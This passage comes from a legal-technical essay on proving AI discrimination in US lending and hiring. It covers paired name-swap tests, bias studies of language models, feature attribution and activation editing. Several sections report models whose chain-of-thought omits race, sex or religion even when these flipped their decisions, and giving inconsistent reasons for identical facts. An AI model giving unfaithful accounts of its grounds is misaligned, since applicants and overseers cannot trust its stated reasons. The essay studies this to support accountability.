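Someone who would forbid only intentional discrimination has to accept the lender's model in both worlds, unless a person chose Z to keep members of B out. The difficult case is a lender that compares default rates by group, learns that it is in world 1 and keeps using Z. Prince and Schwarcz would treat a firm that knowingly keeps a discriminatory model as discriminating intentionally, but under *Feeney* knowledge of an effect is not enough to show intent. A lender could then knowingly use Z to do what it may not do with a field for race. Treating knowledge as intent, however, gives lenders a reason not to compare default rates at all, a problem that James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich raise in work that Tschantz discusses.

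Under an outcome rule, the lender must justify both models, because members of B are accepted at a quarter of the rate for A. If the lender only has to show that Z predicts default, it succeeds in both worlds. Prince and Schwarcz therefore doubt that current disparate impact law can control proxies. Grimmelmann and Westreich argue that an employer should have to explain why its model's scores correlate with good performance, not merely show that they do. A lender held to that standard would lose in world 1, where the only explanation is that people with Z mostly belong to B.

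A duty to give reasons does not help the applicant tell which of the two worlds she is in. In both, the lender can truthfully write that it refused her because of her account at that bank. She could learn more only if the law also made lenders publish default rates by group and feature, which would go well beyond any notice rule in force.

The definition matters most to those who would count a machine's use of a protected ground as disparate treatment even without human intent. Z would not be an inherently discriminatory criterion in Weerts and colleagues' sense, because 100 members of A have it and 100 members of B do not. To cover world 1, supporters of this position would therefore have to extend it to stand-ins. That would be consistent with their reasoning, since the model works there only because it sorts people by group. But the lender could then not defend the model by showing that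 its predictions are accurate, and a court would have to decide how much proxy power to allow in the mixed world.

The extension would also protect some members of the other group. In world 1 the model refuses 100 members of A who default only 10% of the time, because they share a bank with members of B. Like the shopkeeper in *CHEZ*, they might have a claim even though they do not belong to the protected group.

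## Testing an AI system by changing its inputs

A lender needs data on whole groups to find out whether a factor is a proxy, but it can run a paired test with a single applicant's file. The test shows only whether the system would have decided differently if the file had carried a different sign of the applicant's race, sex or age, usually a name. Paired tests suit software better than human decision-makers.

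### How a paired test works

Social scientists developed the method to test human employers. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up résumés, and reported in 2004 that résumés with names common among white Americans received 50% more replies than those with names common among Black Americans. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the rate of contact by 2.1 percentage points.

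An employer who received two identical résumés under different names would become suspicious, so these researchers also had to vary other details and rely on averages. Even a manager who agreed to help could not judge the same file twice without the first reading affecting the second, but software can if it keeps no memory of earlier files.

Suppose an expert takes 2,000 résumés sent to the warehouse company and makes two versions of each. Version A has a name common among white applicants, and version B has a name common among Black applicants. In 1,700 pairs, the screening system treats both versions the same. In 190 pairs only A passes, and in 110 only B does.

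| | B passes | B rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 490 | 190 | 680 |
| A rejected | 110 | 1,210 | 1,320 |
| Total | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 |

The system passes 34% of the A versions and 30% of the B versions, a net gap of 4 points. The 1,700 matching pairs contain no information about which name the system favours, so the usual test, McNemar's, uses only the other 300. If the name made no difference, about 150 would favour each version. The test statistic is

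(190 − 110)² / (190 + 110) ≈ 21.

Chance alone produces a figure above 3.84 about one time in twenty, and a figure above 21 less than once in 100,000 tries.

The ratio of the pass rates is 30 / 34 = 0.88, so the system would satisfy the four-fifths rule. Pairing also makes the gap easier to detect. The same pass rates in two unrelated groups of 2,000 people would differ by about 2.7 standard errors, compared with 4.6 here, because differences in real applicants' qualifications add noise.

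### From a pattern to one applicant

These figures prove a pattern, but a rejected Black applicant who sues has to show what happened to her. Of the 1,400 rejected B versions, 190, or about 14%, would have passed under the other name. Civil courts generally ask what is more likely than not, and if she can show only that she is one of the 1,400, the name probably was not the reason she was denied an interview. Under *Teamsters*, once the government proves that deliberate discrimination was a company's regular practice, the company has to show that it had a lawful reason for rejecting a particular applicant.

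With software, neither side has to rely on the average. The expert can rerun the applicant's file with only the name changed. If she passes, the name was a but-for cause of her rejection in the sense of *Bostock*. If she fails again, the company has a good answer to her claim about the name. The test does not show that anyone intended the result, so in the United States she would still face the dispute over whether disparate treatment requires intent.

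Re-running a file is harder to interpret when the system can give the same file different results. Suppose a language model passes an applicant's file in 40 of 100 runs under her own name and in 62 of 100 under a white name. The gap is about three standard errors, so the name clearly affects her chances. It is less clear whether the name caused her actual rejection. A new run under the white name would pass 62% of the time, but this doesn't show that the name more likely than not made the difference, because 40% of new runs under her own name would pass too. One can instead hold luck constant by assuming that any run that passes under her name would also pass under the white name. Then 22 of her 60 failed runs, or 37%, would have passed under the white name. That seems the fairer measure of the name's effect, but because it is below 50%, it would defeat her claim even though the system put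 her at a real disadvantage. A court could avoid this result by compensating her for the lost chance.

The 14% may also overstate the name's effect. If the system is partly random, some of the 190 pairs split by chance. Chance splits favour each version about equally, so they leave the net gap of 80 pairs roughly unchanged, but the name may have decided as few as 80 of the 1,400 rejections, about 6%. The expert can estimate the effect of chance by running the same version twice and counting how often the results differ.

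A different score does not always lead to a different decision, because a recruiter may make the final choice. The University of Washington describes an experiment in which 528 people chose job candidates with help from simulated AI systems. They showed little racial bias without AI suggestions, but when the suggestions were biased, their choices followed the suggestions. The plaintiff would still need evidence that her recruiter relied on the score.

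### What tests of language models have found

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) used random assignment instead of strict pairs. They gave each of about 361,000 made-up résumés a random name, so the groups had similar qualifications on average. GPT-3.5 then scored every résumé from 0 to 100. Compared with similar white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower.

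With a pass mark of 80, which about 35% of the résumés reached, Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than similar white men, white women were 1.4 points more likely, and Black men were 1.4 points less likely. The scores of all Black candidates and all white candidates differed by only 0.07 points, so the researchers would have nearly missed these differences if they had compared candidates by race alone. The team later found broadly the same pattern in four more models, according to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), a summary by the researchers.

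In this experiment, An's team scored the résumés once and then repeated its statistical analysis on 500 random subsamples, each a fifth of the data. Kim and Eisler mistakenly describe this as 500 rounds of evaluation and take it as evidence that language models behave consistently. The repeated analysis shows that a few odd résumés did not drive the result, but it does not show that the model would score the same résumé the same way twice.

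Other researchers changed the writer's dialect instead of the name. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models texts in African American English or Standardized American English, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". Some texts were translations of each other, so only the dialect differed. The researchers did not tell the models the writer's race. The models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the text was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of these writers and 62.1% of the others. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of writers of African American English and 22.8% of the others.

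The models in that experiment, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, are now old, and nobody tries defendants this way, but the results still show what a test can miss. When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, but the adjectives they linked most strongly to the dialect were all negative. Training on human feedback had improved the models' explicit statements about African Americans but left the hidden associations largely unchanged. A developer that tests only explicit references to race could therefore wrongly conclude that it has solved the problem.

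Tests on newer models often find the opposite bias from the one in human hiring. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They tested each model on 24,024 pairs of profiles for real entry-level vacancies, changing only the name within each pair, and asked for a one-word answer on whether to invite the candidate to a phone interview. The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, favoured the white name in 953 pairs and the Black name in 443, a net gap of 2.1 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the twelve later models with results on sex favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

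Gao's team suspects that developers' efforts to remove bias first overshot and then improved, since the newest OpenAI model in the test, GPT-5.4 mini, showed no clear gap on race or sex. The timing fits this explanation, but the experiment did not examine the models' training. The team also switched off hidden reasoning in OpenAI's newer models, so the results may not hold for a system that writes a chain of thought before it answers.

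In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in a male and a female version for six racial and ethnic groups. The estimates were 1.0% to 2.8% higher on average for the male versions.

But their versions also differed in how they described the candidates, using words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. The team therefore took 300 résumés, swapped the descriptions and the name line (name, title and pronouns) separately, and tested four models in two recruiter roles. The male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while the male name line raised it in only four. Where the name line had a detectable effect, it accounted for a third to three-fifths of the gap.

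### Why the studies disagree

The results conflict even within a single family of models. An's team found that GPT-3.5 favoured women, while Gao's team found that it favoured men. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2025) describes two other studies of one version of ChatGPT 3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias in résumé screening, and the other found neither but did find discrimination based on pregnancy and political affiliation.

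One likely reason is the kind of answer the model is asked for. A score from 0 to 100 can show a difference of a third of a point, whereas a yes-or-no answer changes only for candidates near the cutoff. The wording of the prompt also matters. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment in which acceptance rates varied across 820 versions of a prompt, and another in which simple instructions to avoid bias failed once the researchers added realistic details about the employer. Black and female candidates then had an advantage of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates.

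Results also differ between models. In *FAIRE* (2025), GPT-4o favoured Asian applicants' résumés, especially for jobs in IT and business development, while Llama 3.3 70B penalised them more than any other group's. An average over occupations can also hide gaps. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) used 35,280 AI-written résumés for 98 occupations. The overall gap between men and women was close to zero, but women did worse in some male-dominated occupations and better in some female-dominated ones.

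Some headline figures come from a different kind of system, which converts texts into lists of numbers so that an employer can search for the résumés closest to a job description. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested models of this kind in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* and found that they favoured white-associated names in 85% of tests and female-associated names in 11%. These percentages measure how often the models preferred a group, not by how much, so they are not comparable with a two-point gap in pass rates.

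Because of these conflicts, a published audit gives a court only weak evidence about a particular employer's system. The audit may have used a different version, prompt or kind of job. It can justify a closer look, but the court needs a test of the system that made the decision, run with the employer's own instructions.

### What else a name changes

Keita and colleagues note that a name can signal education, income and citizenship as well as race or sex. In the warehouse example, the white names might be common in graduates' families and the Black names in poorer families. The system might then be responding to class, which US employment law does not protect.

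The expert can check by choosing names that vary in both respects. Suppose the pass rates are as follows.

| | Names common in richer families | Names common in poorer families |
|---|---|---|
| White names | 34% | 32% |
| Black names | 32% | 30% |

The original test compared the top left cell with the bottom right one and found a 4-point gap. Among names of the same class, the racial gap is 2 points, so class accounts for the other 2. Using many names also prevents one unusual name from determining the result. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex, and gives the male and female candidates of each race the same surname.

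A nameless résumé is a poor substitute for one with a name of the other gender. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that one model rated a well-qualified résumé higher with a man's name or a woman's name than with none. An expert who compared only the women's versions with the nameless one would have concluded that the model favoured women.

Changing the name also leaves the rest of the file untouched, so a paired test misses the warehouse model's rule on employment gaps. A language model may pick up much subtler signs of an applicant's sex. In the experiment that Bot Mutiny describes, a classifier could still identify the intended sex of 81% of the AI-written résumés after the researchers removed direct references to it. If a screening model responds to such signs, putting a man's name on a woman's résumé removes only part of her disadvantage, and the test understates the effect of her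 sex.

The expert could also change the wording, but then the two versions might differ in substance. For example, "business leader" and "people manager", two of the phrases Keita's team used, describe slightly different experience. The best solution is the team's method of swapping the name and the wording separately, which shows how much each affects the result and leaves the court to decide which differences matter.

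### Whether race can change while everything else stays the same

In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), a federal appeals court said that a job discrimination case depends on whether the employer would have made the same decision about a worker of another race in otherwise identical circumstances (quoted in Phenomenal World 2019). The paired test seems to be a direct way to answer that question, but Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that the question rests on a mistake about race.

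Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist at Yale, starts from the widely held view that race is a product of history, not biology. Slavery, segregation and unequal schooling gave racial categories their meaning, and names and skin colour are only signs of those categories. An experimenter therefore cannot change race alone, because changing it also changes what everything else in the file means. For example, a Black tester and a white tester might both list a high school diploma. Schools in Black neighbourhoods have been worse on average because of segregation and neglect, so an employer may value the two diplomas differently. Giving the Black tester a diploma from a mostly white school would make him unusual in another way. The researcher has to decide which comparison is fair and cannot settle that question with statistics.

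The same problem arises with sex. If a man and a woman apply for a job in identical skirts, the skirt has a different social meaning on each of them. Whether an employer who prefers the woman has discriminated depends on what one thinks employers should be allowed to expect people to wear.

Kohler-Hausmann considers paired tests valuable evidence, but she thinks they are persuasive because people share a moral judgement that candidates with these credentials deserve the same treatment, not because the tests isolate the effect of race.

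One reply is that the tests don't need to change anyone's race. The statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed treating the employer's perception of race as the cause. Weinberger (2021), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, thinks the test requires even less, because the experimenter can change a signal, the name on the résumé, and observe whether the decision changes without knowing what the hiring committee was thinking. Weinberger agrees with Kohler-Hausmann that deciding which signals count as signals of race takes social knowledge and moral judgement, but he denies that this makes the test unsuitable for detecting discrimination. His version suits software especially well, because a model receives the name as text and nobody has to assume that it perceives anything.

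Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived*, argue that people who perceive someone's race often also perceive other things, such as social class or a likely criminal record. A researcher who holds those things constant may remove part of the effect of race. They accept that tests of discrimination are possible, but want researchers to state and defend their assumptions about what race is and what treatment is fair.

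Courts can avoid much of this dispute because they ask a narrower question. Title VII already forbids employers to count race against an applicant, so a judge does not need a complete theory of race to see why it matters that a rejection disappears when the name changes. The objection has more force when a test finds nothing. If a tester changes an applicant's race in a lender's file but not the census tract, and the decision stays the same, the lender may say that race played no part. Someone who thinks that living in a segregated neighbourhood is part of what race means in the United States would reply that the tester left most of the disadvantage unchanged. A changed decision is therefore much stronger evidence of discrimination than an unchanged decision is of its absence.

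### Who can run the test

Researchers can buy access to general-purpose language models, and most of the tests described here used those models with prompts the researchers wrote. Access to commercial hiring systems is harder to get. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained data on 4 million applications that one vendor's algorithms had assessed for 156 employers. They say they are the only independent group to have studied deployed hiring algorithms at scale. About 26% of Black applicants' applications went to positions where the results showed adverse impact against them. Earlier work had missed this disparity because it pooled all the positions. Researchers can use such records to study outcomes, but not to test how changing an applicant's name would affect the result.

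An outsider could submit pairs of applications through an employer's ordinary application page. One pair was revealing in the iTutorGroup case because the company allegedly used a fixed age limit, but small effects take many more pairs to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 4-point gap in the warehouse example at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 730 pairs, and the employer might notice that many near-identical applications. Federal computer crime law is less of an obstacle than it was. Kim and Eisler point out that the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) limits liability to people who obtain information that is off limits to them. It is still uncertain whether testers who never wanted the job could sue over what they found.

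A plaintiff already in court can ask the judge to order access to the system. The vendor will probably object that this would expose trade secrets, but a paired test needs no source code. A neutral expert could run the files on the vendor's own computers and report only the results. Kim and Eisler propose giving regulators a right to audit, but that would be less useful here because it covers aggregate results and would not let anyone submit a changed file.

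These tests depend on access to the version of the system that made the decision. In the test by Gao's team, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white names, but its successor, GPT-4o mini, favoured Black names by 0.6 points. Testing the newer model could therefore suggest the opposite bias to the older model's.

The employer can keep the résumé as the software read it, the prompt, the settings, the cut-off and any random seed (the number that fixes the program's random choices). It usually cannot keep a language model that runs on a developer's servers. The employer's contract would have to require the developer to keep each version available for as long as applicants can sue, or at least to give notice before retiring it so that someone can test it first. Gao's team treated a model's least random mode as fully deterministic, but Keita and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee identical outputs.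 Even with the original version, therefore, an expert should run the plaintiff's file many times under each name.

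## Whether explanations and model internals can prove an AI's grounds in court

Rerunning an applicant's file with another name shows whether the name mattered, but not what else the system responded to, and many plaintiffs cannot get the access they need to do this. Their lawyers may turn to other evidence of the system's reasons, such as a calculation of how much each input counted, the reasoning the model wrote, or the numbers inside the model. Judges will probably start from the procedure courts already use to infer reasons that a human decision-maker does not admit.

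### How courts infer a person's reasons

In 1964 the aircraft manufacturer McDonnell Douglas laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, who then joined a protest that blocked the roads to its plant. When he later applied for a mechanic's job, the company rejected him, citing the protest. In *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), the Supreme Court set out the steps for proving discrimination in such cases. The applicant must first show that he belongs to a protected group, that he was qualified for an open job, that the employer rejected him, and that it kept looking for people with his qualifications. The employer must then give a lawful reason. The applicant can still win by proving that this reason is a pretext, or cover, for discrimination. The Court said it would be especially relevant if the company had kept or rehired white workers who had done something equally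 serious.

Under *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), the employer only has to produce evidence of a reason for its decision. It does not have to prove that the reason was the real one. A jury that disbelieves the employer may infer discrimination but does not have to. That inference depends on the assumption that people who lie about a decision probably have something to hide.

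This assumption does not carry over easily to software. Suppose the warehouse company says that its model rejected a woman for lack of experience, and an expert shows that experience barely counted. The company may not have lied but simply trusted a poor explanation tool, so the false reason is weaker evidence of discrimination than it would be if a manager had given it for their own decision.

Since 1991, a Title VII plaintiff has also been able to win by proving that a protected characteristic was "a motivating factor", even if other factors contributed. If the employer then proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, the court can declare a violation and award legal fees, but it can't award damages or order the employer to give the plaintiff the job. Under *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), someone who sues for disparate treatment by age has to prove that age was a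 but-for cause, meaning that the employer would not have made the same decision without it.

Evidence about an AI system can therefore show that a protected ground was *available* (the system received it or could infer it), *used* (it influenced the system's outputs) or *decisive* (the applicant would otherwise have passed). Availability proves little, since any manager who interviews a woman knows her sex. Use roughly corresponds to a motivating factor and decisiveness to a but-for cause, although an American plaintiff may still have to show that a person intended the result.

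This evidence can improve on what courts have now even if it is imperfect, because people are poor witnesses to their own reasons. Kim and Eisler call human cognition "the original black box." In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position, and almost all denied that the position had affected their choice.

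### What feature attribution measures

Most feature attributions for scoring models rely on the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team. Applied to a model, it treats the inputs as the team and the score as the winnings. The credit for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of inputs, v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S are known, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In words, one reveals the inputs one at a time, notes how far the score moves when input i appears, and averages over all possible orders.

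Suppose the warehouse company's model has two inputs, sex and a two-year employment gap, and gives these scores.

| | No gap | Two-year gap |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 70 | 60 |
| Woman | 65 | 40 |

A man without a gap scores 70 and a woman with one scores 40, a difference of 30 points. Changing the sex first lowers the score by 5 points, to 65, and adding the gap then lowers it by another 25. Adding the gap first lowers the score by 10, to 60, and changing the sex then lowers it by another 20. Averaged over the two orders, sex accounts for 12.5 points and the gap for 17.5, which add up to 30.

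The figure of 12.5 shows that the model used her sex, but not whether her sex was decisive. With a cut-off of 55, her sex was a but-for cause, because a man with the same gap scores 60 and passes. Adding 12.5 points to her score would wrongly suggest that she would have failed anyway, since it brings her only to 52.5. With a cut-off of 62, the man fails too, so her sex was not decisive, although the attribution is still 12.5. The expert has to rerun her file with the sex changed to learn which case applies.

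Attribution methods can also disagree about whether a model used a protected characteristic at all. Take a model that never receives anyone's sex and gives 70 points without a gap and 40 with one. As in the earlier example, 150 of 500 female applicants and 100 of 1,000 male applicants have a gap, so the average score is 65, and a woman with a gap is 25 points below it. The calculation needs a score for the case where only her sex is known, so the expert has to fill in the missing input somehow. If the expert draws it at random from all applicants, knowing her sex changes nothing, and the whole 25 points go to the gap. If the expert draws it only from other women, the expected score is 61 (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 40). Her sex then gets

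½ × [(61 − 65) + (40 − 40)] = −2 points,

and the gap gets the other −23.

One honest expert could thus testify that her sex did not affect her score, and another that her sex lowered it by two points. The two-point figure arises because women have more gaps, which matters for disparate impact but does not show that the model used sex. The zero can mislead in the other direction, because the figure is zero for every model without a field for sex, even one that marks down graduates of women's colleges. An expert could add up the credit for all the inputs that signal sex, but the parties would then argue about which inputs those are.

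The choice of baseline also affects the explanation, as it does when a lender picks the main reasons for refusing credit. In a 2022 paper on the "disagreement problem", Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found that popular attribution methods often rank the inputs differently and that practitioners have no principled way to choose between them. Researchers have also shown that a company can make after-the-fact explanations look innocent while its model continues to use a protected characteristic, so an explanation prepared by one side alone deserves little weight.

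A language model's inputs are words. A résumé may contain several hundred, and even twenty form about a million sets, so software can only sample the sets. Deleting words at random also produces text unlike anything an applicant would submit, and the model's response to such text may be weak evidence of how it processed her actual résumé.

### What models leave out of their reasoning

A chain of thought looks more like a manager's own account, with the advantage that the model writes it before the decision. If the model writes that a candidate's sex counts against her, a plaintiff has something close to an admission. Researchers have mostly studied cases in which a factor changes the answer but the chain of thought does not mention it.

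*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) describes the experiment mentioned earlier, in which instructions to avoid bias failed under realistic prompts and Black and female candidates gained an advantage of up to 12 percentage points. The models decided whether to interview candidates using 111 real IT résumés with names that signalled race and sex. The realistic prompts included a company's name, location and a description of its culture. The advantage was about as large when the researchers removed the phrases about diversity from one company's description.

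Asking models for reasons did not reliably remove the racial gap in their answers. With Meta's company description, three commercial models showed a gap of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no, and no measurable gap when they reasoned first. The gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Keyword searches and a review by another model found no mention of race or sex in the written reasoning.

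In one scenario, Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length, selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, changing the name changed the model's decision, but its reasoning never acknowledged race or sex. The true rate of acknowledgement in such cases is probably below 5%.

A rejected white or male applicant could try to use results like these. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held unanimously that members of a majority group face the same standard of proof under Title VII as anyone else.

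*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) searched for factors that models left out of their explanations, without deciding in advance what to look for. A language model read a few application files and suggested details that might matter. The researchers then produced two versions of each file, one with more of that detail and one with less, and had seven models make hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They flagged a factor if it shifted decisions by more than chance and if the models cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

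In hiring, five of the seven models showed unmentioned effects of sex, in favour of women, and five showed unmentioned effects of race, in favour of Black candidates. Most of these effects were between 3 and 5 percentage points. In lending, Gemma 3 27B approved applicants who seemed proficient in English 4.8 points more often, and those who wrote formally 4.4 points more often. Neither trait is a protected characteristic, but favouring either could disadvantage immigrants, and few lenders would think to test for it.

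Claude Sonnet 4 evaluated two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, giving the applicant's debts relative to income as the reason, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. The inconsistency is visible only when one reads the two explanations together. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. The paired explanations resemble the evidence that the Supreme Court wanted in *McDonnell Douglas*, which would show an employer treating the same conduct as disqualifying for one group and excusable for another.

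Such a pair is still weak evidence about one applicant, because the researchers ran each version once and some decisions would have flipped by chance. About a third of the flagged effects also had 95% confidence intervals that included zero, and the method can confuse an intended change with an accidental one in the same file. But when Arcuschin and colleagues tested the method by planting hidden biases in a model, it found 34 of 40 and identified the direction correctly each time.

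A chain of thought that mentions a protected characteristic is also ambiguous. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions it described demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting", which shows only that they were available. In admissions it sometimes counted them in an applicant's favour because they added diversity, which is better evidence of use. A company that chose the model that mentions race less often would have fewer such statements in its records, but its system would not necessarily be fairer.

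*Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in the reasoning and answers of five models. The correlation between the two was below 0.6 in most cases, so in those cases bias in the reasoning accounted for less than 36% of the variation in the bias of the answers (0.6² = 0.36). The paper concludes that models with biased decisions do not always have biased thoughts, "unlike human beings". This contrast seems to overstate how well people's thoughts match their decisions, given how the stocking shoppers explained their choices.

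If an AI's chain of thought does not mention a ground, that is hardly any evidence that the AI did not use it. A court has reason to take an explicit statement that the AI used the ground seriously, but such a statement does not show that the ground was decisive.

### Evidence from inside the model

A language model reading a résumé turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them in dozens of successive layers. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to recognisable ideas. Researchers find a pattern for race by averaging the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, then subtracting one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of possible activations, and a résumé's position along it indicates how strongly the model represents the candidate as Black or white.

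Karvonen and Marks used such directions to remove the bias they had found. At every layer they replaced the activations v with

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u,

where u is the direction for race or sex, ⟨v, u⟩ is the file's position along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If files with white names average 3 on this scale and files with Black names average 7, the midpoint is 5. A file at 6.4 moves to 5, and so does every other file, while the rest of the activations stay the same.

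In Mistral Small 24B, the realistic prompt had raised the racial gap in interview rates from about 2 points to 11, and the edit brought it close to zero. Across the four open models the researchers edited, the remaining gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. They had derived the directions from made-up scenarios, so the edit was not just fitted to the résumés used in the test.

This is stronger evidence that a model used race than an attribution or a chain of thought, because the researchers changed the model's representation of race and its decisions changed too. The same method can help with proxies. In another test, Karvonen and Marks removed other signs of race and added membership of an alumni group at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, or at Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The models favoured the candidates from the Black colleges,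 and the researchers' edit, built from explicit signs of race, removed most of the difference, so the models were apparently treating the college as a sign of race. The researchers acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige or region, but an employer that blamed the gap on prestige would have to explain why editing the representation of race removed most of it.

An expert could also run one applicant's file with and without the edit. If the decision changes, the model's representation of her race may have been decisive. But the edit can have side effects. It changed average acceptance rates by up to 1.8 points even when there was no bias to remove, and it lowered one model's score on a general knowledge test by 3.7 points. The expert would need to show that the edit doesn't change the decisions on similar files.

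Finding a protected characteristic inside a model proves much less than changing it and seeing whether the output changes. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) built an internal direction for expertise from sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years." They asked three small models professional questions and mentioned the user's race, sex or income. These details changed the models' internal estimates of the user's expertise, but race and sex had little effect on how complex the answers were.

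The same direction could affect hiring. When the researchers pushed Gemma-2-2B's activations towards expertise, its hiring rate rose from 49.6% to 74.6%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 24.8%. But this does not show that expertise explained any model's ordinary decisions. The Llama model's hiring rate fell from 95.3% to 41.2% when it was pushed away from expertise, yet without interference it seemed to rely on other attributes. A plaintiff who had evidence only of the internal difference would have shown that the model could be biased, but the defendant could reply that the bias never affected a decision.

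Internal evidence also depends on which stage of a model's training is examined. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on candidates for 177 occupations, with race, gender and disability stated openly. Models that had received further training on good answers chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but chose disabled candidates 6% less often. Comparing ten models before and after this training, the researchers found that it had multiplied the advantages for women and Black candidates about fivefold and more than doubled the penalty for disability. This is useful evidence about responsibility, since the developer does that training, usually without the employer's involvement.

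They then measured how the training had shifted each characteristic's effect on hiring odds inside one model, Olmo-3-32B. At the last layer, the shift for disability was −0.083, consistent with a penalty. Averaged over all layers, it was +0.049, smaller than the shifts for sex and race. A plaintiff's expert would prefer the last-layer figure, and the employer's expert the average. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026), a study of how models encode race and ethnicity, describes the information as spread over many units, with some models emphasising geography or language and others culture or history. A single direction may therefore miss part of this information.

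### Discovery and trade secrets

A vendor can object in discovery that its model is a trade secret, but federal courts do not treat trade secrets as absolutely privileged. Rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge limit how a party discloses them, for example by allowing only outside lawyers and experts to see the material. The vendor generally has to show that disclosure would harm it, and the plaintiff then has to show that she needs the information for her case.

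The access a plaintiff needs depends on the kind of evidence. An attribution requires thousands of queries to the system but, like a paired test, no access to its code. For a chain of thought, she needs only the text, if someone saved it. Internal evidence requires the model's weights, which an employer that rents a commercial language model does not have. Karvonen and Marks could edit only open models, whose weights anyone can download. To get the weights of a closed model, the plaintiff would have to subpoena the developer, which is not a party to the case and regards them as among its most valuable property. A judge may well decide that a claim over one job does not justify the burden.

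In a dispute over teachers' jobs in Houston, the school district had evaluated teachers with scores from a private company that kept its method secret. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial. He reasoned that if a public employer's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret intact. Private employers have no constitutional duty to provide due process, so an applicant to the warehouse company could not make this argument.

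Kim and Eisler consider trade-secret objections a secondary problem, because most people never learn enough to sue. *Mobley* partly supports this view. Maatman and colleagues explain that attorney-client privilege, rather than trade secrecy, kept Workday's bias tests from the plaintiffs. But *Mobley* has so far been mainly about outcomes, and trade secrets would matter more in a case that depended on the model's grounds for its decisions.

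### Expert evidence under Rule 702

Expert testimony in federal court about an AI's internals or explanations of its decisions must satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The side that calls the expert must show it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) lists factors a judge can consider, including whether anyone has tested the method, its known error rate and whether other specialists accept it.

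A Shapley value is easy to defend as mathematics but harder to defend as an explanation of why the model rejected someone. The value depends on the baseline and on how the expert fills in missing inputs, so a careful judge would ask the expert to justify both choices and report how much the result changes under other reasonable ones. If the attribution changes little and a rerun confirms it, it should usually be admissible.

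Experiments with planted biases could supply the error rates that courts consider under *Daubert*. Arcuschin and colleagues knew which biases were present in their check, so they could count the ones their method missed. But the check covered only one model, and a hidden bias that researchers write into a prompt may be easier to find than one that comes from training. To test a method that edits a model's internals, an expert could train a copy of the employer's model to prefer one group and check whether the method detects the change.

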